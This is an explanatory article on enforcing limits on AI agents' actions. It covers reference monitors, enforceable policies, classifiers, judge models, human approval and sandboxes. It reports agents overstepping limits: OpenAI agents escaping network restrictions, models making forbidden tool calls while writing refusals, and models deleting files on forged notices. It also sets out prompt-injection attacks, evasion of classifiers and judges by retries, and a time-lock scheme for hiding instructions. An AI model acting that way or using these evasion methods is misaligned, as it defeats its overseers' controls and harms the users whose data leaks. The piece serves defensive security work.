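# Formal guarantees on what AI agents can execute

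## What a guarantee on an agent's actions consists of

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. People use agents to handle mail, write and run code, and operate websites. The model produces only text, and the software interprets part of that text as requests to run a command, change a file or send a message. Most of an agent's usefulness and most of its capacity for harm come from this step.

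Developers can limit what an agent does in two broad ways. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, instruct it in a prompt, or have a classifier or a second model judge what it writes. The results of these model-side checks depend on a model's behaviour. Developers can also put a mechanism outside the model, between its output and everything that output could affect, that permits or rejects each action under an explicit rule. A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a statement that holds for every output the model could produce, given stated assumptions. An outside mechanism can provide such a guarantee, while model-side checks cannot, but the guarantee usually covers less than the mechanism's owner wants and holds only while the assumptions do.

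### The agent loop and the action boundary

One pass through the loop has four steps.

1. The software assembles the context: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, any notes the agent stored in earlier sessions, and the results of its actions so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces output. This is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that the software run a named function with given arguments.
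3. The software runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models cannot run customers' code, so every call to a customer's own tool makes a round trip through the customer's application. Each trip lengthens the context. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent. One sentence from a user can therefore trigger more actions than anyone would want to approve by hand.

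The action boundary is the set of interfaces through which an agent reads or changes anything outside the model. It lies between the second step and the third. File access, command execution and network traffic cross it, and so do writes to the agent's stored memory, because a note saved today enters the context of a later session. Text that doesn't cross the boundary has no effect, so if a model requests the deletion of a database and the software doesn't run the request, the database is still there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, therefore does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if something blocks it before execution.

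An application's developer cannot always intercept a tool call before it runs. Anthropic distinguishes tools that run in the customer's application from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. A server-side tool has usually finished running by the time the application sees the call, so a monitor inside the application would be too late to block it. The developer can only choose whether to enable the tool at all.

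In the second step, the model receives the system prompt, the user's request, the stored notes and any email from a stranger as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text. Developers can insert markers to show where the email begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and whether the model treats them as a boundary depends on its training. Older systems can enforce a boundary between data and instructions. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute anything in it, and a database can accept user-supplied text separately from the command, so that the text never becomes part of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no equivalent separation inside language models, and reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers. This lack of separation makes prompt injection possible, in which text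 in data the agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions.

### An office assistant and a malicious email

For example, an office assistant might have four tools: `read_mail`, `read_file`, `send_mail` and `save_note`. A user asks it to summarise today's mail and send the summary to a manager. One of today's messages, from a sender outside the company, contains a request to send the payroll file to an address the user has never seen.

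The trace is the ordered record of the actions an agent has taken. If all goes well, it looks like this:

```
read_mail(today)
send_mail(to: manager, body: summary)
```

If the injection works, it looks like this:

```
read_mail(today)
read_file(payroll)
send_mail(to: stranger, body: payroll file)
send_mail(to: manager, body: summary)
```

The manager gets the summary in both traces, so a user who judges by the outcome has no reason to suspect anything. Every call in the bad trace also uses a tool that the assistant is allowed to use. The task requires sending mail, and on another day the user might well want a file read. The bad trace is wrong because of the combination of the file, the recipient and the sender who instigated it. Neither trace uses the `save_note` tool, but it allows a delayed version of the same attack, because a note that records the stranger as a trusted contact would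 still be in the context tomorrow, when nobody is looking at the email any more.

### Policy, trusted computing base and complete mediation

One simple rule for the assistant is that `send_mail` may deliver only to addresses in the company directory. Turning this rule into a guarantee requires three things.

The policy is the rule that states explicitly which actions or information flows the agent may carry out. A user, an administrator or the application's developer has to set it. In the scheme described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, outside content can never expand the agent's permissions by itself, so an email stating that the stranger now belongs in the directory does not change what the agent may do.

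The next part of the guarantee is the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the reference monitor, which runs outside the model and permits or rejects each action according to the policy. It also includes the operating system, any isolation mechanism, the policy, and the data the policy relies on, here the directory. Tools are mostly outside the trusted computing base, but at least part of the mail code belongs to it, because the monitor reads the recipient's address from the tool call and the mail code must then deliver to that address and no other.

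Finally, the guarantee requires complete mediation, meaning that no action reaches a protected resource without passing through the reference monitor. If the mail program sends to addresses in a copy field that the monitor ignores, mail can leave unchecked and the rule gives little protection.

Put together, the guarantee reads:

> For every sequence of outputs the model could produce, if the trusted computing base works correctly and every action passes the reference monitor, then the trace satisfies the policy.

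One can prove such a statement without knowing how the developers trained the model or how cleverly the attacker worded the email, but the statement covers only the policy. On the bad trace, the directory rule stops the third call but not the second, so the payroll file is now in the context. The model may still copy salaries into the summary that goes to the manager, who is a permitted recipient.

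A measured failure rate is different from a guarantee. To measure it, a tester runs the agent against a set of attacks and counts how many succeed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic assurance, and that the probability depends on the inputs and their context. Its example is a hypothetical monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. Suppose the other 1 per cent is pure chance and an attacker can send a hundred emails. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who can search for inputs on which the monitor fails does much better than that, and a failure rate measured on past attacks places no bound on what such a search will find.

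The same complaint about testing is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, discussed "tiger teams", groups of experts who tested a computer system by trying to break into it. A team that gets in has found a flaw. From a team that fails, the report concluded, one learns only that the security of the system is unknown. (No known team had yet failed.)

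The Air Force's problem was closer to the agent problem than its date suggests. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it, so a designer had to assume that some program inside the machine was hostile. The panel behind the report settled on the reference monitor as the most promising idea, and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements one:

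- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, always.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson then checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check while most of the supervisor code ran on a program's behalf. The supervisor itself could be counted as the monitor, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to examine exhaustively, and penetration teams had already broken it several times. One popular design for agents, in which a second language model judges the first one's tool calls, also conflicts with the requirement that the monitor be small. The second model has billions of parameters, and no existing method can analyse it completely.

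Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including complete mediation and least privilege. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The assistant does not need `read_file` to summarise mail, so if the developer withholds it for this task, the bad trace stops at the second call, before any question about recipients comes up. The paper also recommends starting from no access and listing what is allowed, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and is soon reported, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

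Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. Their caution makes sense for agents, because least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions once and show them to the user at installation. An agent's task is given in ordinary language and may change with the next sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that someone or something must therefore work out the least privilege for each new task, and do so securely. For example, if the user asks tomorrow for last year's budget to be sent with the summary, the agent will need `read_file` again.

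### What a monitor that watches one run can enforce

Even a small, tamper-proof monitor that is always in the path cannot enforce some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies these policies for mechanisms that watch the steps of a single run and halt the program when its next step would break the policy. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections. Such a monitor has information about what has happened so far, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

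Schneider derives from this three conditions that any policy the monitor can enforce must meet. Let σ be a finite or infinite run, and let p(σ) mean that σ passes the monitor's test.

- *Runs count one at a time.* A set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in the set.
- *No later step repairs a violation.* If p fails for a finite trace τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The program might stop right after τ, so the monitor cannot let a bad trace pass in the hope of better things to come.
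- *A violation shows in finite time.* If p fails for σ, it already fails for some finite prefix of σ.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, and if it does happen, the step at which it did can be identified in the trace. The theorem is that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce every safety property, however. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the mail server" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

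Schneider's example of an enforceable rule, that nothing may be sent after a file has been read, fits the office assistant. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every call. A `read_file` call moves it to "file read", where no transition permits `send_mail`. The good trace stays in "no file read" throughout. The bad trace enters "file read" at its second call, and the monitor halts it at the third.

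This works only if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending. Schneider warned that some may be hidden deep in the system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later had a sound rule about sending but an incomplete list of what counts as sending. It asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran `ping`, a network diagnostic, without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an injected instruction could use `ping` to leak secrets from the developer's machine.

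The rule "the manager eventually receives the summary" is unenforceable. Any trace without the summary could still continue into one that contains it, so no finite prefix proves a violation and the monitor never has grounds to act. Adding a deadline, such as "no more than twenty tool calls without sending the summary", turns the rule into a safety property. The monitor can enforce this by halting the agent before the twenty-first call, but the manager still has no summary. A monitor that can only halt the agent can block forbidden actions, but it cannot ensure that the agent completes a required one. Monitors that can insert their own actions escape part of this limitation, for instance by sending a prepared message.

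Noninterference, the rule that most people would want against the malicious email, falls outside the class for another reason. It means that changing secret or untrusted inputs cannot change what a protected observer sees or what a protected action does. For the assistant, it might mean that the recipients and attachments of `send_mail` stay the same whatever the outsider writes. Checking this requires comparing a run with the malicious email to a run with other text in its place, but a monitor has access only to the run that takes place.

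Two bits are enough to show the obstacle. Let x be the bit the outsider writes and y the bit the assistant sends. Suppose the possible runs (x, y) of one system are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Either output can accompany either input, so y reveals nothing about x. Suppose a second system has only the runs (0,0) and (1,1), so that y always copies x. Both of these runs are also runs of the first system, so a monitor that accepts every run of the first must accept every run of the second. The copying can be detected only from the whole set of runs, not from any single run. This is a simplified version of Schneider's argument, and it shows that noninterference violates his condition that runs be judged one at a time.

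A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and excludes the unwanted influence, but also excludes much else. For example, "No `send_mail` after reading outside mail" stops the bad trace but also the good one, because a summary of today's mail is supposed to depend on today's mail. Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and permits actions based on those labels. The practical question is how much useful work its stricter rules still allow. The same question applies to noninterference theorems for particular agent designs.

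### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a process, and enforce security in the system around it. "Untrusted" means that the security argument may make no assumption about how the model behaves, not that the model is presumed malicious. The argument must hold if the model is well-meaning but confused, if an email has taken it over, if training has left it with aims of its own, or if somebody has planted a backdoor in its parameters. It follows that the model is also a potential attacker of the monitor, so any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile input.

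As evidence, the paper analyses eleven real attacks on deployed agents and identifies which classical principles each one violated. It finds a failure to control information flow in all eleven, a breach of least privilege in six and a gap in complete mediation in three. Advocates of the principles classified the attacks retrospectively, so the analysis makes it plausible that the principles would have helped, but it does not test whether an agent built on them would have stayed useful.

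*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on model-side checks alone. Instructions in natural language are ambiguous, and an adversary's change to the input can produce a prohibited action even from a model that always gives the same output for the same input. The paper keeps model-side checks as an additional layer, and concedes that they already reduce successful attacks substantially and that outside controls require engineering effort and reduce speed and convenience.

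A more serious objection is that a capable enough agent will find a way around whatever confines it. In 2026, OpenAI agents in internal training and evaluation runs got around their network restrictions. With no outside attacker directing them, they compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists incomplete mediation among the failures, since OpenAI had restricted direct connections but a shared service for software packages could make outside requests for the agents.

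The diagnosis looks right, but it offers limited reassurance. Incomplete mediation doesn't refute a guarantee that depends on complete mediation. But one of the best-funded laboratories in the field failed to achieve complete mediation, and the more skilled the agent, the more damage it can do through an overlooked path. When outside enforcement fails, engineers can find the unguarded path, close it, and check that it is closed. If the meaning of the policy stays fixed and the enforcement stays correct, narrowing the permitted actions also preserves every earlier exclusion. This follows from Schneider's observation that ruling out further runs never violates a safety property. Retraining a model gives no such assurance. Taken to its limit, though, narrowing produces a useless monitor that permits nothing.

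Even flawless enforcement does not establish that the policy captures what people meant. The directory rule, for example, allows the assistant to mail the payroll file to every employee in the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this gap as an open research problem.

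## What checks on outputs and stated intent can and cannot do

The directory rule lets the assistant mail salaries to any colleague because the rule covers only addresses, not the meaning of messages. Model-side checks are meant to assess that meaning.

None of these checks guarantees a limit on the agent's actions. A refusal is text, and the software that runs tool calls does not check for it. That software can be set to run only the calls that a classifier or a second model approves, but the approval is itself a model's output and may be wrong on an input nobody tested.

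### Prompts and trained refusals

A developer might add a line to the office assistant's system prompt telling it never to follow instructions found in an email. The line becomes part of the model's context and changes how likely the model is to produce each possible output, but it is not a separate check that reads emails and decides what to allow.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured the effect of such a line. They gave six frontier models of early 2026 mock tools for handling sensitive records in six regulated fields, including finance, law and drug trials, and asked for data that the rules forbade. Fixed code, not a model, decided whether each tool call was forbidden. One version of the system prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. Another urged it to call tools proactively.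 The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instruction | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The safety instruction helped every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 still attempted a forbidden call in more than a quarter of its runs with it. In separate runs where the prompt encouraged tool use, five of the six models did worse than with the neutral prompt. Much of the apparent safety also came from models making no tool calls, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 74 per cent of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11 to 24 per cent had no forbidden call, depending on the model.

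Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, got a similar result with small open-weight models, a single web-retrieval tool and 296 harmful requests. A warning in the system prompt, a discouraging tool description, or both reduced harmful calls by 14.2 percentage points on average. With both in place, the models still made the call on 6 to 72 per cent of harmful requests.

Unlike a prompt, refusal training changes the model's parameters. But developers mostly train and test refusal on text, and an agent also outputs tool calls. The office assistant could write that it cannot share payroll data and, in the same turn, request `send_mail` with the payroll file attached, and the software would run the call.

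Even with the safety instruction, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs, about 5 per cent, in which the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused in its final text. GPT-5.2 did worst when the prompt encouraged tool use, with forbidden calls accompanying 211 of its 266 refusals. Because the study scored the last message, after all the calls had finished, some of these refusals may have come from a model that fetched the records and then declined to reveal them. That would be a partial success for a lookup, but a later refusal cannot undo an email that has already been sent. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal alongside 33.6 per cent of harmful calls.

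Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead compared separate runs, putting each harmful request to five open-weight models as plain chat and again with tools available. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The low figure is again largely due to inaction, since Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the tool runs also named specific tools, so the wording changed as well as the setting. All five models are well behind the current frontier, so their rates should not be read as estimates for newer systems.

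The same study looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's internal activations largely governs refusal. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction for each model by subtracting the average activation on benign prompts from the average on harmful ones. In four of the five models, activation along the direction fell when tools were present, and in all five a low value predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the value from the chat version prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling any tool. Increasing the activation further nearly eliminated unsafe calls but also suppressed legitimate tool use or degraded the output, so the direction looks more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for preventing them.

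Refusal training carries over in part to tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse in plain text, with no tools involved. Harmful tool calls fell but did not disappear in the three combinations of model and training recipe that still used the tool for benign requests. Training on tool calls directly is the obvious next step and would probably reduce harmful calls further, but it would not guarantee a limit on them.

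### Classifiers and adaptive attackers

An input classifier scores the stranger's email before the model processes it, and an output classifier scores what the model produces. The software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary mail.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences with attacks adapted to each. Automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored the results and improved the candidates over many rounds, using plenty of computing power. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Attack success rates exceeded 90 per cent for most of the defences, whereas most of the originally reported rates were near zero.

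- Two prompting defences, one of which marks the untrusted data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions while the other repeats the user's request after that data, went from about 1 per cent attack success on a fixed set of attacks to over 95 per cent.
- A model trained to resist injection went from 2 to 96 per cent.
- Three of four detectors failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.
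- A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and looks for matching tool calls. It failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95 per cent against one who knew its design.

The attackers had advantages that an ordinary criminal may lack. For example, when they targeted detectors, their automated search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Security engineers usually assume attackers have this much access, because a defence that depends on a secret design tends not to work for long. Still, showing that the defences could be broken does not show that every attacker will break them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

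Measured resistance to prompt injection has improved since then. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the benchmark differs from those that Nasr and colleagues used, so the results are not directly comparable. A 5 per cent success rate for a persistent attacker is a real improvement on 95 per cent, but it is still a poor basis for letting an assistant with access to the payroll read mail from anyone.

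*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The record so far supports this, but researchers have proved only narrower limits.

### What a filter cannot decide

Some tool calls contain a whole program. An agent with a command line can write a script and ask the software to run it. A filter may then have to judge from the script's text whether running it would send the payroll file to an outsider.

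Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, rules out a perfect filter of this kind. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In the payroll case, if a filter always gave a correct answer, it could be used to tell whether any program P that sends no mail finishes. We could build a program Q that runs P to the end and then mails the payroll file. Q mails the file if and only if P finishes, so the filter's answer about Q would also settle whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for every program.

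The theorem covers less than people sometimes claim. It doesn't apply to a plain call such as `send_mail(to: stranger)`, where the check only has to look up an address in a list. It assumes programs with no limit on time or memory. It rules out only filters that must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one.

A conservative filter approves a script only if it can establish that the script is harmless. For example, it could accept only scripts in a small language with no network functions and no way to call other programs. Such a filter rejects many harmless scripts, including any that contain mail code in a branch that never runs. But if its analysis is correct, it never approves a script that sends mail, which is a guarantee in the strict sense. A monitor at the mail interface doesn't have to predict what a script will do, because it acts only when the script tries to send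 something.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove limits for filters that judge ordinary text. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a random number r, and takes as the solution

> r^(2^t) mod n

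Someone who knows p and q can shrink the exponent and finish quickly. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to square the number t times, one after another, so extra computers don't help.

The proof encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Software that writes text chooses randomly between possible words, and the construction replaces those random choices with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction. The resulting text still reads as innocent. A model built for the purpose recovers both from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs for much less time than the model cannot distinguish this text from an ordinary prompt.

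The assumptions matter a good deal here:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it is in use.
- The filter must let innocent prompts through with high probability, and innocent prompts must vary a lot. An interface that accepts only ten fixed commands is outside the theorem.
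- The theorem says that some model defeats the filters. The proof constructs that model, and there is no claim that any model on the market behaves this way.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model. Another theorem covers filters on outputs. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This standard of harm is also constructed for the proof.

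Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. Their theorems are about recognising harm, so they don't rule out a reference monitor that checks a stated rule. An instruction hidden in an email by their method might pass every classifier and take over the assistant, but the directory rule would still block mail to the stranger because it only checks whether the address is in the directory. The theorems are relevant, however, to a monitor whose policy is "nothing harmful". If the harm is in the wording of a message to a permitted colleague, a reference monitor is no better at catching it than any other filter.

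### A second model as judge

A judge model reads a proposed tool call, usually with some of the context, and returns a verdict on whether the software should run it. The bad trace looks like an easy case, because a competent judge should reject a call that mails the payroll file to a stranger.

The developer has to choose what the judge reads. If it reads the email, the stranger can write text aimed at the judge as well as at the assistant. If it reads only the user's request and the proposed call, the stranger has less influence over it, but the judge may lack the context to recognise a legitimate exception. In both cases, the judge has the weaknesses of any machine-learning model. Nasr and colleagues warn that this applies even to the models researchers use to score attacks.

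Anthropic has published figures for one such judge, the model-based classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to allow commands that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. It catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 per cent of benign commands. The 83 per cent figure doesn't measure performance against an attacker trying to fool the classifier.

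An agent that meets an obstacle often tries again. If the judge catches each harmful attempt 83 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of four passes is

> 1 − 0.83^4 ≈ 0.53

So a check that catches five harmful actions in six becomes roughly a coin toss after four tries.

The assumption that attempts are independent is probably false. If the judge always catches some kinds of action and always misses others, and the agent keeps repeating the same action, the probability that at least one attempt passes stays at 17 per cent. If failures are spread out so that no two attempts both pass, the probability rises to 68 per cent. These are the lowest and highest possible values as long as each attempt, taken alone, has a 17 per cent chance of passing. An agent that learns from a rejection and rewords its request breaks that condition, and then the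 83 per cent figure sets no limit on the probability.

The Opus 4.7 results may reflect the more favourable kind of dependence. If each attempt independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 9.5 per cent. Anthropic reports 5 to 6 per cent, even though the attacker was adapting. Perhaps some of the test scenarios resisted every attempt. Rounding could also explain the difference, since the single-attempt figure is approximate.

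Developers can limit retries without improving the judge. If software outside the model ends the session at the first rejection, an attempt can do harm only if it passes before any rejection, and the probability of harm drops back to 17 per cent. A simple monitor can enforce such a rule well. But the rule would also interrupt honest work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 200 benign commands would have about a 55 per cent chance of ending early, if the false alarms are independent.

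### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text for signs that the agent has recognised an attack or is planning something forbidden, to try to catch a bad action before it becomes a tool call. But the software runs only the call, and nothing guarantees that the call matches the reasoning.

Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20 per cent of the time. Their own study also found the opposite problem, where models explicitly recognised a risk in their reasoning and still attempted forbidden calls. In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and stated that it should not help bypass security measures. It then left the matter to the tools' own access controls and requested four production passwords and keys.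 An external rule blocked the requests. A keyword classifier labelled 222 of Claude's 254 forbidden-call runs as recognising a risk and going ahead anyway.

That last number may be unreliable, because keyword scoring has failed badly on this same question. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a forged instruction still act on it. It is a single-author preprint released without code or data, and its corrected version of October 2026 withdraws the original headline result. In the first version, GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forgery in 98.7 per cent of runs and to delete the files in 99.3 per cent. However, the scoring had counted phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as detections. When Leong repeated the experiment with two other models judging the full responses, they agreed on a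 detection in none of the 150 responses.

The corrected experiment placed a forged notice ordering file deletion in an agent's memory and asked ten models to analyse the notice before acting. The models called the deletion tool in 509 of 3,000 runs. In 25 of those 509 runs, both judges found that the response also expressed doubt about the notice. Sampling at temperature zero produced many repeats, so those 25 runs contain only 12 distinct responses.

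Models that express doubt mostly don't go on to act, so a monitor that looks for doubt would have stopped only about 5 per cent of the deletions. It would have missed the other 484, where the model either found the notice plausible or gave no clear sign of suspicion. It would also raise false alarms. When told to check for forgery, Claude Sonnet 4.6 voiced suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 runs.

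Asking the model to reflect reduced deletions, sometimes to zero, but the effect depended on the wording. With one version, GPT-4.1-mini's output expressed doubt in 141 of 150 runs, and the model deleted files in 6. With a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, its output expressed no doubt and it deleted files in every run.

Scoring the action itself can be just as difficult. In a larger test, Leong ran 50 forged notices on 29 models, for 14,294 valid trials. The rule fixed in advance counted a deletion only if the tool call named the protected folder, and gave an average rate of 1.21 per cent. But models often named the folder above it, and deleting that would normally delete the protected folder too. Counting those calls as well raises the rate to 12.9 per cent, and counting every deletion call raises it to 20.2 per cent. Leong chose the second rule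 after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated, so no single figure settles how often the models failed. Anyone who quotes an agent's failure rate or writes a rule to block failures should say which actions count.

### Human approval

With human approval, the software shows a person the proposed action and waits. If the person refuses, the software does not carry it out. Approvals are less reliable because they depend on what the dialog shows, whether the person understands it, and whether they are still paying attention.

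Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. Approving automatically and interrupting when necessary may be a sensible way to work, but it relies on someone noticing when the agent goes wrong, which is harder with long commands or several agents running at once.

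Expertise also matters. A programmer can usually tell what a shell command will do, but an office worker asked to approve the same command won't understand it.

Approval also covers only the actions that wait for it. Anthropic describes three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the user had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the folder. In reference monitor terms, this was a failure of complete mediation, not a fault in the dialog itself.

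In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to launch Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a routine task but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because every run used the same prompt, the results don't measure how often phishing works in general, but they show that the model's training helped little in this case once the employee had been fooled.

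The other checks had little evidence to act on either. Defences against prompt injection look for text that departs from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. The equivalent for the office assistant would be a user who copies the stranger's request into the chat as their own. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in such a case: the agent must be unable to read the credentials or unable to send them out.

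### The case for keeping the checks

Defenders of model-side checks can accept all of this and still have good reason to want them, because models can often judge meaning and fixed rules cannot. Nawal and colleagues replaced either the topic or the requested action in 147 harmful requests with something neutral. Changing the action shifted the models' tendency to call the tool by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for changing the topic. When asked only to summarise the same web page, the models called the tool 95 to 100 per cent of the time. So the trained decision depends on what the user wants done, not only on whether the subject is forbidden. The effect of the action is uneven, though, and in one of the seven models it was reversed.

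A classifier that stops crude attacks also leaves fewer for the next layer to handle, and a judge with few false alarms spares people from approving hundreds of harmless commands. It also helps to check what tools return before the agent reads it. Anthropic points out that once a malicious document has steered the agent, the log may contain only a successful, authorised call, with nothing to alert an investigator.

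Sometimes no suitable outside rule exists. If salaries turn up in the summary for the manager, a rule about recipients won't block it, while a judge might well notice them. If the judge misses them, the directory rule still keeps the salaries inside the company.

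## Sandboxes and network limits

The directory rule keeps salaries inside the company only if every message goes through `send_mail`. Suppose the developer gives the office assistant a fifth tool, `run_code`, so it can write a short script to add up the expense claims in today's mail. A script can open files and network connections directly. If the stranger's email takes over the assistant, a script could read the payroll file without `read_file` and send it through a mail server without `send_mail`, bypassing the monitor that checks recipients.

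A sandbox can close these routes. It is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. The script still runs, but its attempts to reach anything outside those limits fail.

### From system-call filters to virtual machines

To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common forms of isolation differ in what handles those calls. The table lists these forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

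| Form | What enforces the limit | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The machine's kernel, following rules for one program | The kernel, through any call the rules leave open, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The same kernel, which gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, or a setting that exposes part of the host machine |
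| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program that answers the system calls, with kernel restrictions on that program | The user-space kernel, then the host's kernel through the few calls still open |
| Virtual machine | The processor and a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several | The hypervisor, an emulated device or the processor |

On Linux, seccomp lets a program permanently give up system calls it doesn't need. A seccomp filter can check a system call's number and simple arguments, but it can't read a file name that an argument points to, so rules about particular files need another mechanism. The Linux tool bubblewrap starts a program with a file system that contains only chosen folders. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a written profile of permitted operations. These restrictions add almost no overhead, but they depend on the same kernel that receives the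 attacker's requests. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, mostly drivers that any one machine never loads, but the rest is still far larger than the supervisor that Anderson in 1972 thought too big to examine.

Containers combine many of the same kernel features, so the order of the first two rows is approximate. A tightly restricted program can be better confined than one in a carelessly configured container.

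gVisor, which Google developed, puts another layer in between. It answers most system calls from its own implementation of Linux, written in a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. gVisor itself may make only a small set of calls to the host's kernel, which leaves most of that kernel's flaws out of reach. The price is speed, and some programs don't work under it.

A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls the guest but still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. The weak point is often the software that imitates disks, network cards and displays, because it has to process whatever data the guest supplies. Amazon therefore built Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, with only a handful of these imitated devices.

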